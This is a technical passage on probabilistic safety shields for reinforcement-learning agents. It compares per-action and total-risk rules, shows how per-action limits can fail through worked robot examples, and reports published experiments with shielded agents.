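With a horizon of three steps and λ = 0.02, the shield allows the robot at the junction only to wait. The probability that the robot has crashed is 0.634 after 100 waits, and it will eventually crash with probability 1. Taking the road, which the shield blocks, would have ended the run with a total risk of 0.05.

The short horizon is part of the problem because it lets the robot postpone danger. But the gap remains with an unlimited horizon. With λ = 0.06, the shield then lets the robot wait, at a risk of 0.0595, or take the road, but blocks the aisle. These risks are correct, since a robot that waits once and then takes the road crashes with probability 0.0595. After waiting, however, the robot is back in the same state, so it may wait again.

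| Waits before taking the road | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0595 |
| 2 | 0.0689 |
| 10 | 0.141 |
| 50 | 0.425 |
| 100 | 0.652 |
| Never takes the road | 1 |

Two waits are enough to exceed 0.06, although every single action stays below it.

The damage depends on the agent. If the robot waits with probability w at each decision and otherwise takes the road, its total risk r satisfies

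r = w · (0.01 + 0.99 · r) + (1 − w) · 0.05

For w = 0.5 this gives 0.059, which is within the limit, so a builder who tests the shield with an agent that picks allowed actions at random would see nothing wrong. For w = 0.9 it gives 0.128, and for w = 0.99 it gives 0.523.

A trained agent may well do worse than a random one. Most learning algorithms discount later rewards, so a crash far in the future counts for less than an immediate one. Jansen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.8 in their experiments, so each step of delay reduces a reward or penalty to 80% of its value. Suppose a crash at the junction carries a penalty of one point and reaching the goal gives no reward. The average discounted penalty is then 0.01 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.048 points for waiting forever and 0.05 for taking the road, so the agent would learn to wait until it crashes.

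Heck and colleagues measured such failures by comparing the total risk of shielded agents with a threshold ν, the largest acceptable probability of a violation over the whole run from the initial state. In one benchmark, the agent manages the power of a device and tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. A greedy agent with no shield had a total risk of 0.479. With a threshold of 0.01, the additive shield allowed every choice this agent made, so the risk stayed at 0.479. In the larger of two drone benchmarks, an agent that acted at random was certain to violate the property without a shield. With a threshold of 0.05, the additive shield reduced its risk to 0.101, a large improvement but still about twice the threshold.

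### A bound for the additive rule

A short derivation, not a published theorem, gives a bound that holds for unlimited-horizon risks. The excess of action a in state s is Q(s,a) − V(s). The safest action has an excess of 0, and the additive rule limits the excess of every allowed action to ε.

Now follow the minimal risk V of the agent's current state through a run. It starts at V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. If the agent takes action a in state s, the average of V over the next states is Q(s,a), which equals V(s) plus the excess of a. The safest actions therefore leave V unchanged on average, and any other action raises it by its excess. Since V is 1 after a violation and never below 0, the probability that a violation has occurred cannot be higher than the average of V. This gives

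Pr(violation) ≤ V(s₀) + expected sum of the excesses along the run

If the agent makes at most N decisions, it follows that

Pr(violation) ≤ V(s₀) + N · ε

N counts only the decisions in which the agent departs from the safest action. Moves by chance or by other agents do not add to N, because V already includes their effect.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows how tight the bound can be. An agent chooses twice between a harmless action and one that causes a crash with probability 0.1, then faces an unavoidable crash risk of 0.1. The minimal risk at the start is therefore 0.1. Each risky action has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so its excess is 0.09. For an agent that takes both risky actions, the bound is 0.1 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.28, and the true risk is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The two differ because the agent reaches the second choice only 90% of the time.

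At the junction, waiting has an excess of 0.0095. For ten waits followed by the road, the bound is 0.145, close to the true risk of 0.141. For 100 waits, the bound reaches 1 and is useless, although the true risk is 0.652. Limiting the excess of each wait does not limit the total risk unless the number of waits is also limited.

The absolute rule has a similar bound. An action that passes has a risk of at most λ, so its excess is also at most λ, and a fallback to the safest action adds nothing. The total risk is at most V(s₀) + N · λ. Suppose a taxi makes 100 decisions on a trip, and its builder applies to each decision the 0.5% limit that Jansen and colleagues suggest for one. Even if a harmless action is always available, so that V(s₀) = 0, the bound is 50%. If the taxi accepts a new 0.5% chance of a crash at every decision, it has a 39% chance of crashing on the trip.

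A builder can also use the additive bound in reverse to choose ε. If the whole run may have a risk of at most ν, then

ε = (ν − V(s₀)) / N

is small enough. With ν = 0.1 and at most 20 decisions at the junction, ε is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The shield then blocks waiting altogether, although the robot could wait five times, take the road and still have a total risk of only 0.097. Dividing the acceptable risk equally among all possible decisions wastes most of it if the agent makes only a few. Shields that limit the total risk avoid this by keeping track of the risk already taken.

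### A much weaker bound for the relative rule

The relative rule allows an action if its risk is at most V(s)/δ. Each decision can therefore multiply the average minimal risk by 1/δ, and after N decisions

Pr(violation) ≤ V(s₀) / δ^N

With unlimited-horizon risks and δ = 0.5, the robot at the junction may wait or take the road. The bound is 0.1 after one decision and doubles with each further decision, so it exceeds 1 after the fifth.

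In some models the risk does grow this fast. Suppose a robot walks along a corridor with 21 exits. Leaving through the first exit causes a crash with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and each later exit is twice as dangerous as the one before. At the last exit, a crash is certain. The safest action is always to leave at once, but walking on only doubles the risk, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it every time. After 20 allowed decisions, the robot is at the last exit and cannot avoid the crash. An additive shield with ε = 0.04 would make the robot leave at the exit with a risk of 1/16, because walking on would add another 1/16.

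A single action allowed by a δ-shield can make it impossible to keep total risk within a threshold ν. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any δ and any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP where this happens. In their construction for δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of about 0.141. The shield allows both because half of 0.141 is less than 0.1.

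The bound is useful in one case, when V(s₀) is 0, because it then stays 0 for any number of decisions. The relative rule allows only actions with zero risk, and these lead only to states where zero risk is still achievable. This strictness makes the rule awkward in such states, but it also provides the classical guarantee.

### Why a moving horizon breaks the sum

Both bounds rely on the fact that Q(s,a) averages the same values V that the shield uses at the next decision. With a fixed horizon this is no longer true. Q_k(s,a) averages V_(k−1) over the next states, but once the agent arrives, the shield looks k steps ahead again and uses V_k. The average of V_k after the action is

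V_k(s) + excess + average of ( V_k(s′) − V_(k−1)(s′) )

The last term is the risk that is newly included when the horizon moves forward by one step. It is never negative, and the shield never counts it toward the risk of any action.

At the junction with k = 3, this term accounts for the whole problem. Waiting is the safest action, so its excess is 0 and even a shield with ε = 0 allows it. But V_3 at the junction is 0.0199 and V_2 is 0.01, so each wait adds a risk of 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.0098. These amounts accumulate until the crash is certain. If the additive bound held for three-step risks, the total risk could not exceed 0.0199, however often the robot waited.

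If every run has the same fixed length, the builder can fix the sum by shortening the horizon by one step after each action. In a run of 100 steps, the shield uses a horizon of 100 for the first action, 99 for the second and so on. The values then match, and the additive bound holds with V_100(s₀) in place of V(s₀). However, the shield then needs a separate table for each number of remaining steps. For the warehouse model with 24,000 states, whose table has 32,000 numbers, this means 3.2 million numbers, or about 26 megabytes. Near the end of the run, the robot may also take actions whose danger comes only after step 100, which is acceptable only if the run really ends there.

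The additive bound also holds for the stricter risk, which counts a robot as crashed if it is outside a permanently safe region at the end of the horizon. A longer horizon cannot raise this risk, so moving the horizon forward never adds to the sum.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale for unlimited-horizon risks if value iteration stops too early, because another round would still raise the values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) therefore start from upper bounds on the minimal risk, chosen so that another round would not raise them. The additive bound holds with these upper bounds in place of V.

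### Testing the shielded model

The bounds need no further model checking, but they can be far too high. A builder who has the complete model can compute the worst total risk exactly. Jansen and colleagues define the shielded MDP as the original model without the blocked actions. Any agent that runs under the shield follows some policy in this smaller model, so its highest violation probability covers all agents, including those that randomize or remember the past. The query is:

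```
Pmax=? [ F "crash" ]
```

Pmax is the right choice here because it gives the highest probability of harm an agent could cause with the actions that remain, although it is the wrong choice for the risk of an action. If this probability is at most ν, the shield keeps every agent within the threshold, as far as the model is accurate.

For the junction, the builder only has to delete the lines for the blocked actions from the PRISM file. If the run has a limited length, the query needs a step bound, such as F<=100.

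| Shield at the junction | Actions left | Worst risk, 10 steps | Worst risk, 100 steps | Worst risk, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.354 | 0.739 | 1 |
| λ = 0.06, unlimited horizon | Wait, road | 0.132 | 0.649 | 1 |
| λ = 0.02, k = 3 | Wait | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1 |
| λ = 0.055, unlimited horizon | Road | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Over ten steps, the shield with λ = 0.02 looks better than the one with λ = 0.06. Over an unlimited run, both fail completely, and only the unlimited-horizon shield with λ = 0.055 passes for any threshold below 1.

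For a large model, a script can do the same calculation with the usual recursion, taking the highest risk among the allowed actions instead of the lowest among all actions. In states where no action meets an absolute limit, the script must keep the fallback action, as the real shield does. If the builder deletes every action in such a state, PRISM by default treats the resulting deadlock as safe. With λ = 0.01 and no fallback, the junction would pass the test with a worst risk of 0.

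If the shield loosens δ when the agent makes no progress, the test should use the lowest δ the shield can reach. Some shields, such as those of Heck and colleagues, apply their rule to the average risk of a randomized choice. For these, deleting single actions is not enough, and the recursion has to take the highest risk among all allowed mixtures of actions.

A shield may fail this test because of a policy that no sensible agent would follow. The builder can then hold the trained policy fixed and check its risk alone, as Brorholt and colleagues did with PRISM for their final policies. In their aircraft environment, the default policy's risk of 8.3% exceeded the 5% limit on each action, though the fallback rule and the estimated probabilities contributed. A result for one policy no longer applies once further learning changes that policy.

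Jansen and colleagues consider a shield that calculates each action's risk as if the agent will make the most dangerous choice at every later step, and allows the action only if that risk is at most λ. Over an unlimited run at the junction, this gives waiting a risk of 1, the road 0.05 and the aisle 0.3. A limit of 0.06 therefore allows only the road, and the total risk is 0.05.

But Jansen and colleagues warn that this rule can leave the agent without any allowed action and may be too restrictive. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.05 to a place where a crash risk of 0.3 is unavoidable, and otherwise to safety. Its worst-case risk is 0.015, so it passes a limit of 0.06. But if the agent reaches the dangerous place, every action there exceeds the limit. The rule can be too restrictive because it counts dangerous later actions that the shield itself would block.

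### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A better shield might seem able to limit the total risk without blocking any policy that respects the limit, as the classical shield does for zero risk. Heck and colleagues prove that for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield can do this. They extend the two classical guarantees to a threshold ν:

Strong safety: whatever policy the agent proposes, the policy that results from the shield's corrections has a total risk of at most ν.

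Strong permissiveness: the shield leaves every policy with a total risk of at most ν unchanged.

The proof for ν = 0.5 uses a model with only two decisions, which can be pictured as two rooms. The robot enters the left or right room, each with probability 0.5. In either room it can stay, which is harmless, or jump, which always causes a crash.

| Left room | Right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
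| Stay | Stay | 0 |
| Jump | Stay | 0.5 |
| Stay | Jump | 0.5 |
| Jump | Jump | 1 |

A strongly permissive shield must leave the first three policies unchanged, and a strongly safe shield must change the last one. Suppose the agent follows the last policy and the robot is in the left room, about to jump.

A shield that changes the jump must also change it for an agent that would have stayed in the right room, because the two agents have the same history and propose the same action. The second agent has a total risk of 0.5, so the shield is not strongly permissive.

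If the shield lets the robot jump in the left room, it must change the jump in the right room, or the total risk would be 1. It then also changes that jump for an agent that would have stayed in the left room. That agent's total risk is 0.5 as well, so again the shield is not strongly permissive.

The threshold applies to the total risk across both rooms, but the shield has information only about the room the robot is in. Memory doesn't help, because a robot in the left room has never been in the right one. The shields in this proof already have a record of how the agent randomized its earlier choices, and that doesn't help either. A shield would need information about what the agent would have done in the other room. Someone with the complete policy could work this out and compute the total risk before the run. But the proof concerns shields that work for any agent and use only the choices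 it makes during the run, which is what a builder needs while the agent is still learning.

Heck and colleagues also state the underlying problem generally. If a shield allows two policies, it must also allow any policy that matches one or the other on every path. A shield that allows both the agent that jumps only on the left and the one that jumps only on the right must therefore allow the agent that jumps in both rooms.

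Other thresholds need only an extra random step at the start. For example, with ν = 0.1, the robot could crash immediately with probability 0.05, reach the two rooms with probability 0.1 and otherwise be safe. If p is the risk once it reaches the rooms, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.1 · p. This is at most 0.1 exactly when p is at most 0.5, so the same proof applies.

Limits on single actions can be too strict or too lenient to enforce a risk threshold over a whole run. In the two-room model, a jump has a risk of 1 and staying has a risk of 0, so the absolute rule with λ = 0.5, the additive rule with ε = 0.5 and the relative rule with any positive δ all block both jumps. The resulting shield is strongly safe but rejects two policies that meet the threshold. At the junction, the absolute rule with λ = 0.06 allows a policy that is certain to crash.

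The theorem still allows both guarantees in some models. At the junction, the robot faces another decision only if it has waited and survived, so all its decisions lie on a single path and the shield observes all of them. For an agent that doesn't randomize and a threshold of 0.1, a shield that counts waits can allow five and then require the road. The total risk is at most 0.097, and the shield never interferes with a policy that meets the threshold, because a sixth wait would raise the total to at least 0.106.

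## Shields that limit the total risk

Counting waits works at the junction because every wait carries the same risk. In most models, actions differ in risk and their outcomes are random, so a shield has to track the risk itself. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) do this by adding a number q to the agent's state. This number is the highest acceptable probability of a violation from that point on, and it starts at the total-risk threshold ν.

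### Dividing the allowance among the next states

Whenever the agent takes an action, it also assigns an allowance q(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the action only if both of these conditions hold:

Σ P(s,a,s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, summed over s′

q(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every next state s′

The new allowances therefore cannot exceed the current one on average, and each must be at least the minimal risk of its state, because otherwise even the safest policy would exceed the allowance. An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so its allowance is always 1.

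Suppose ν is 0.1 at the junction. If the robot waits, the possible crash uses up 0.01 × 1 of the allowance. The remaining 0.09 covers the 99% chance that the robot is still at the junction, where its new allowance is 0.09 / 0.99 = 0.0909. Each wait changes the allowance from q to (q − 0.01) / 0.99, so over five waits it falls to 0.0909, 0.0817, 0.0725, 0.0631 and 0.0536. A sixth wait would leave 0.0441, which is less than the junction's minimal risk of 0.05, so the shield blocks it but still lets the robot take the road.

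After five waits, the robot has 0.0036 more allowed risk than it needs for the road. It can use this remainder by randomizing, and the shield then averages over the actions as well as the next states. For example, the robot can wait a sixth time with probability 0.38 and otherwise take the road, provided it takes the road after the sixth wait. On its first decision, it could enter the aisle with probability 0.2 and take the road with probability 0.8, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 is exactly 0.1.

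The agent can also divide the allowance unevenly. In the two-room model, where ν is 0.5 and the robot enters each room with probability 0.5, the agent can give one room an allowance of 1 and the other 0. The robot may then jump only in the room with allowance 1. Jumping in both rooms would require an average allowance of 1, which exceeds ν.

The shield therefore permits every policy that meets the threshold and no policy that exceeds it. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns shields that observe only the agent's choice of actions. Here, the agent must also declare how much risk it will take in each room before it knows which one it will enter, which gives the shield information that those shields lack.

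The declaration makes the method harder to use with a finished agent, because its policy doesn't produce allowances. A builder could instead set the division in advance, for example by giving every next state its minimal risk plus the surplus q − Q(s,a), capped at 1. The total risk still can't exceed ν, but the shield becomes less permissive. In the two-room model, both rooms would get 0.5, so the robot couldn't jump with probability 1 in either.

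### What the allowance guarantees

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk is at most ν for any policy that picks actions and allowances based on the current state and allowance. The average allowance starts at ν and can't rise from one step to the next. Every violation carries an allowance of 1, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the average allowance, which is at most ν. The proof doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so the bound also holds for an untrained agent.

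The guarantee applies to each episode separately. With ν = 0.01, an agent that trains for 500 episodes may cause five violations on average. A builder who can't accept any violations during training has to train in a simulator or choose a much smaller ν.

Their other main theorem is that, if the shield uses the exact minimal risks, the best policy under it earns as much reward as the best of all policies with a total risk of at most ν, including those that use the whole history. This holds because any policy that meets the threshold can give each next state an allowance equal to the policy's true risk from there. Both conditions then hold at every step, so the shield never has to interfere. The best policy under the shield needs no memory beyond the state and the allowance. The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but a learning algorithm may fail to find it.

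In practice, the shield uses certified upper bounds on V. The achievable reward approaches the optimum as these bounds become tighter, provided that at least one policy has a total risk strictly below ν. This requirement, called Slater's condition, leaves room for error in the bounds. If ν were exactly 0.05 at the junction, taking the road would meet the limit with no margin. The builder then couldn't set up the shield with an upper bound of 0.0501 on the junction's minimal risk.

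Both theorems assume a finite MDP whose safety-relevant transition probabilities are known, but the rewards can be unknown. If the true probability that waiting leads to a crash is 0.03 rather than the assumed 0.01, a robot that uses its five waits and then takes the road has a total risk of 0.184, not 0.097. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities conservatively and improving the estimates during learning, but they leave this to future work.

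The minimal risk of the initial state also has to be at most ν. A robot that drives among forklifts forever has a minimal risk of 1, so it can't meet any threshold below 1. The builder then has to define a run that ends, such as one delivery or one shift. If the run ends after a fixed number of steps, the state has to include the number of steps left.

### Training with an allowance

A neural network usually has a fixed number of outputs, while the number of permitted action mixtures varies with the state and the allowance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by having the agent output a first-choice and a second-choice action along with the allowances. If the allowance covers the first choice, the agent takes it. If the allowance covers only the second, the agent mixes the two, giving the first as much probability as the allowance permits. If the allowance covers neither, the agent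 uses a weighted average of the permitted mixtures.

They tested the shield with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in six environments:

| Environment | States | Threshold ν | Longest episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Coloured zones and bombs, simple | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Coloured zones and bombs, randomized | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
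| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| PAC-MAN with one ghost | Over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent keeps a buffer from running empty but may use the fast refill in at most half of the steps. In the grid worlds, the robot sometimes moves in a direction it didn't choose, so any path beside a bomb or lava carries some risk. The safety model for PAC-MAN leaves out the coins.

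The shielded agent met the threshold throughout training in every environment. It reached the maximum reward of 1, or nearly 1, in the bomb and bridge worlds. It converged within 100,000 steps, usually slightly later than PPO without a shield. The gap was larger in the bridge worlds, where the unshielded agent walked straight towards the goal while the shielded one had to find the bridge or a way around the lava.

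Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compared their method with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that learn to respect a limit on violations. Both seemed to learn the limit, but neither achieved a good reward in all the environments. The strict thresholds may have put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with ν = 0.5. In four environments, neither algorithm converged within a million steps. In the simple bomb world and media streaming, CPO reached the best policy but took much longer than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge. The shielded agent started with an accurate safety model, whereas the other two had to learn about the dangers from experience. The comparison therefore shows how valuable such a model is, but it does not establish which method is better when no model exists.

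### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

Heck and colleagues build shields for agents that declare no allowances. At each decision, the shield receives only the probabilities with which the agent picks its next action, and it can store the earlier ones. These probabilities describe the agent's behavior only along the path it took, so the shield also needs an assumption about how the agent would behave on all the other paths.

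The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. It calculates

V(s₀) + Σ Pr(path up to decision i) · (risk of choice i − minimal risk at decision i)

where the sum covers every decision so far, including the current one, and the risk of a choice is the average of its action risks. If the result is at most ν, the shield lets the choice through. Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

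At the junction, each wait has an excess risk of 0.0095. The calculated total is 0.0966 after the fifth wait and would be 0.1056 after the sixth. With ν = 0.1, the optimistic shield therefore allows five waits, the same number as the allowance. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the threshold, so it has strong permissiveness.

The optimistic shield does not limit the total risk, however. In the two-room model with ν = 0.5, a jump in the left room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the calculated risk. The shield allows this jump because it calculates the risk as if the robot would have stayed put in the right room. If the robot enters the right room instead, the shield calculates the risk as if the robot would have stayed put in the left room, so it allows the jump in the right room too. An agent that jumps in both rooms always crashes. Similarly, with 100 equally likely rooms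 and a threshold of only ν = 0.01, the shield would allow a jump in every room.

The optimistic shield provides weak safety, which means that on every path, the executed choices are consistent with some policy that meets the threshold. In their conclusion, Heck and colleagues list it among the shields that guarantee safety, but their theorem proves only weak safety and their results label it unsafe.

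The pessimistic shield allows a choice only if the total risk would stay within ν even if the agent acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else, including at its later decisions. This limits the total risk for every agent. The shield is also weakly permissive, meaning that it blocks a choice only if some policy above the threshold has made exactly the same choices so far.

The pessimistic shield doesn't let the robot at the junction wait even once, because the most dangerous plan after one wait is to wait forever, which makes a crash certain. It lets the robot take the road because that ends the robot's decisions with a risk of 0.05. A robot that randomizes between waiting and taking the road may wait with a probability of at most about 0.05.

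The two shields give different results on the earlier example from Heck and colleagues, in which an agent may take a crash risk of 0.1 twice before it faces an unavoidable third one. The threshold is 0.2. Suppose the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.5 on its first decision. If it acts safely from then on, its total risk is 0.145, so the optimistic shield allows the choice. If it takes the risky action on its second decision, its total risk is 0.2305, so the pessimistic shield blocks the choice.

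### Shields with no room for another policy

Some safe shields permit more than the pessimistic one. In the two-room model, a shield can allow a jump on the left and forbid it on the right, or the reverse. Either shield limits the total risk to 0.5, and neither can permit any further policy without exceeding that limit. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. They prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield for any achievable threshold, although the general proof doesn't provide an algorithm for finding one.

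A model can have infinitely many saturated shields. In the two-room model, for every p between 0 and 1, one such shield lets the robot jump with a probability of up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The threshold doesn't determine which shield to use, so the choice depends on which behaviour is more useful.

The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield does. This explains why it can fail, since it combines permissions that are safe separately but not together. For a robot that doesn't randomize, the shields compare as follows:

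| Shield | Junction, ν = 0.1 | Two rooms, ν = 0.5 | Total risk always at most ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, extended to the safest actions | Road only | No jumps | Yes |
| Pessimistic | Road only | No jumps | Yes |
| Saturated | Up to five waits, then the road | A jump in one room | Yes |
| Optimistic | Up to five waits, then the road | A jump in both rooms | No |

### Adding choices one at a time

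To get close to a saturated shield, Heck and colleagues start with the extended classical shield and add choices from a log of an agent's past choices. Each entry consists of a choice and the full history that led to it. For each entry, the algorithm provisionally permits the choice after that history and calculates the highest total risk that any agent could then reach. It makes the permission permanent if this risk is at most ν and discards it otherwise.

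The calculation works backwards from the longest recorded histories. After each history, it takes the riskiest permitted choice. Where the log ends, it uses the minimal risk V, because the shield then permits only the safest actions. For a log in which the robot at the junction keeps waiting, the highest total risk rises from 0.05 to 0.0595 with the first permitted wait and to 0.0966 with the fifth. The algorithm rejects the sixth wait, which would raise the risk to 0.1056.

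Every shield built this way keeps the total risk within ν. Heck and colleagues also prove that, for all the choices in the log, the shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield. But the result depends on the order of the log. If the log starts with a jump in the left room, the algorithm accepts that jump and then has to reject the one in the right room, even if the second is far more useful to the agent. A builder can reduce this problem by filtering the early entries with another shield.

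Besides exact matches, the shield permits any mixture of choices permitted after the same history. Otherwise, randomized choices would make the log grow quickly. Permitting mixtures doesn't raise the highest total risk, because the risk of a mixture lies between the risks of its parts. Checking whether a new choice is such a mixture requires solving a small linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints.

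The episode-updated shield doesn't need an existing log. It starts as the extended classical shield, records the choices the agent proposes during an episode, and adds the acceptable ones afterwards. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. At the junction with ν = 0.1, a robot that always proposes to wait has to take the road immediately in its first episode. In the second, it may wait once. If it never crashes, it may wait all five times from the sixth episode on.

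Heck and colleagues call this shield "online" and the version built from a log "offline". Elsewhere, "online" usually means that a shield computes its risks while the agent runs, and "offline" means that it computes them beforehand, so "log-built" is a clearer name for the second version.

Updating the shield after every proposal, so that the agent can use an acceptable choice immediately, can break the limit on total risk. Suppose the robot in the two-room model is in the left room and proposes to jump. The algorithm adds the jump, finds a highest total risk of 0.5 and permits the jump. If chance had put the robot in the right room, the algorithm would have added that jump instead, with the same result. The robot can therefore jump wherever it ends up, and its total risk is 1.

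Updates between episodes avoid this because the shield is fixed before chance picks a room. If it permits the jump on the left, it forbids the jump on the right in the same episode. The agent's total risk in every episode is then at most ν, even though the shield changes between episodes.

A permission tied to a full history applies only to that history, so a robot permitted to pass a crossing after one sequence of moves needs a new permission after any other. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested a memoryless version, which permits a choice in a state regardless of how the agent got there. At the junction with ν = 0.1, this version can't let the robot wait with probability 1, since the same permission would apply after every wait. It can let the robot wait with probability up to about 0.847 at each decision, which keeps the total risk at or below 0.1.

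### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with 15 states, a power-management problem with 797, and two drone-delivery problems with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. They used three agents in each model. The greedy agent pursued reward and ignored safety, the timid one had learned to prefer safe actions, and the random one picked every available action with equal probability. With three thresholds for each model, there were 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold.

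The additive shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of them, while the episode-updated, log-built and memoryless shields never did. The table shows six combinations. Each entry gives the total risk, followed in brackets by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Model and agent | Risk without a shield | ν | Classical | Additive | Episode-updated | Log-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
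| Power management, greedy | 0.479 | 0.01 | 0 (77.1%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.010 (79.0%) | 0.010 (79.2%) |
| Corridor, timid | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0 (2.0%) | 0 (2.0%) | 0.100 (40.6%) | 0.100 (40.6%) |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0 (20.7%) | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.160 (53.8%) | 0.200 (65.6%) |
| Small drone, timid | 0.014 | 0.2 | 0 (55.4%) | 0.014 (about 100%) | 0.009 (81.0%) | 0.011 (85.5%) |
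| Small drone, random | 0.962 | 0.2 | 0 (72.2%) | 0.052 (83.9%) | 0.000 (72.2%) | 0.000 (72.2%) |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 0 (16.0%) | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.197 (73.3%) | 0.200 (74.3%) |

For the greedy power manager, the episode-updated shield reduced the risk from 0.479 to 0.010. In the corridor, the additive shield was as strict as the classical one, and the new shields allowed about twenty times as many choices by using the whole threshold.

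The last three rows are less favourable. The timid drone pilot had a risk of 0.014 without a shield, far below the threshold of 0.2, yet the episode-updated shield blocked 19% of its choices. The shield can permit only what it has already recorded, and even a small model produces a huge number of histories. This problem is probably worst for the random agent, which rarely repeats a history. Both new shields allowed that agent no more than the classical one did. In the larger drone model, the additive shield allowed more of the greedy agent's choices than the episode-updated shield and also had a lower risk. However, nobody can know in advance that an additive shield will stay within the threshold.

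Whether using history made a shield more permissive depended on the model. In the smaller drone model with ν = 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed only 23.9% of the greedy agent's choices, far fewer than the history-based shields. For the timid power manager with the same threshold, the memoryless shield allowed nearly all choices at a risk of 0.063, while the two history-based shields allowed about 98%, no more than the classical shield.

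The pessimistic shield hardly differed from the classical one in any combination. The optimistic shield usually blocked very little. In the corridor, for example, the random agent's risk was 0.733 without a shield and about 0.73 with the optimistic one, whether ν was 0.05 or 0.2.

The risks of the episode-updated, optimistic and pessimistic shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which may miss later violations. The other risks come from model checking. Under the optimistic shield, which let practically every choice through, the greedy power manager had a simulated risk of about 0.165 at both the strictest and the loosest threshold, but its computed risk without a shield was 0.479. For the episode-updated shield, the proof is therefore better evidence of safety than the simulated figures. The log-built shield's risk of 0.010, computed by model checking, supports the proof.

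Heck and colleagues ran everything on a single processor core with 16 gigabytes of memory. Computing the minimal risks took less than a second for each model. With the greedy agent and ν = 0.2, the shields handled this many decisions per second, including the time for the simulation, and needed this much extra memory:

| Shield | Decisions per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,200–2,900 | 1–11 MB |
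| Optimistic | 1,500–2,400 | 2–10 MB |
| Pessimistic | 1,700–2,600 | 2–10 MB |
| Log-built | 1,600–2,300 | 40–391 MB |
| Episode-updated | 700–1,800 | 72–432 MB |
| Memoryless | 1,200–2,500 | 27–194 MB |

The optimistic and pessimistic shields need little memory because they only keep a running total. The others store permissions, and how many they store depends more on how varied the agent's behaviour is than on the size of the model. For example, the episode-updated shield needed 432 megabytes for the smaller drone model and only 99 for the larger one.

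Long episodes slow the episode-updated shield. In the smaller drone model, it handled 2,200 decisions per second with episodes of 10 steps but only 300 with episodes of 200 steps, which is still under four milliseconds per decision. The log-built shield needed a manageable amount of data. In most cases, it was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps, though the greedy agent in the smaller drone model needed more.

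### Fixing the allowed actions in advance

An older approach computes a safe set of actions for every state before the agent runs. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, call this a multi-strategy. A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that picks only from these sets meets the required limit. The limit can apply to the probability of a violation or to an expected total, such as the number of moves a robot needs to reach its destination. The method also works for stochastic games, where the limit must hold whatever the opponent does.

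Many multi-strategies can be sound, so the builder assigns a penalty to blocking each action and looks for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total. Dräger and colleagues add up the penalties in two ways. With static penalties, every state has equal weight. With dynamic penalties, the total is the expected sum along a run, so blocking an action adds little in a state that the agent seldom visits.

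At the junction with ν = 0.1, the multi-strategy can allow only the road. If it allowed waiting, the robot could wait forever, and the aisle alone has a risk of 0.3. Blocking these two actions gives a total penalty of 2, at 1 per blocked action. These multi-strategies depend only on the current state. A shield that counts waits does better because it can treat the sixth wait differently from the first.

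A multi-strategy can also be randomized, meaning that it picks the permitted set at random on each visit. At the junction, with probability 0.847, it could permit both waiting and the road, and otherwise only the road. The total risk is then at most 0.1, even for a robot that waits whenever it can, and the average penalty falls to about 1.15.

Finding the best multi-strategy is computationally hard because permitting one risky action can leave too little of the allowed risk to permit others. Suppose a robot can end up in any of three rooms, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and a jump in any of them causes a crash. The total risk may be at most 0.4. Blocking the jump carries a penalty of 5 in the most likely room and 3 in each of the others. If the jump with the highest penalty is permitted first, the risk is already 0.3, so both other jumps must be blocked, for a total penalty of 6.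 The best solution blocks that jump and permits the other two, for a penalty of 5.

This is the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With 50 rooms, there are about 10^15 combinations. Dräger and colleagues use the knapsack problem to prove that permissive controller synthesis is NP-hard, for both kinds of penalty and with or without randomization. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Checking a given multi-strategy without randomization is much easier, because a model checker only has to find the highest risk it allows.

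With static penalties, a best randomized multi-strategy may also not exist. Dräger and colleagues give an example that amounts to a robot that may stay or leave at each step but must eventually leave. To ensure that it leaves, it is enough to forbid staying with some positive probability at each step, however small. A smaller probability always gives a smaller penalty, but at zero the robot could stay forever.

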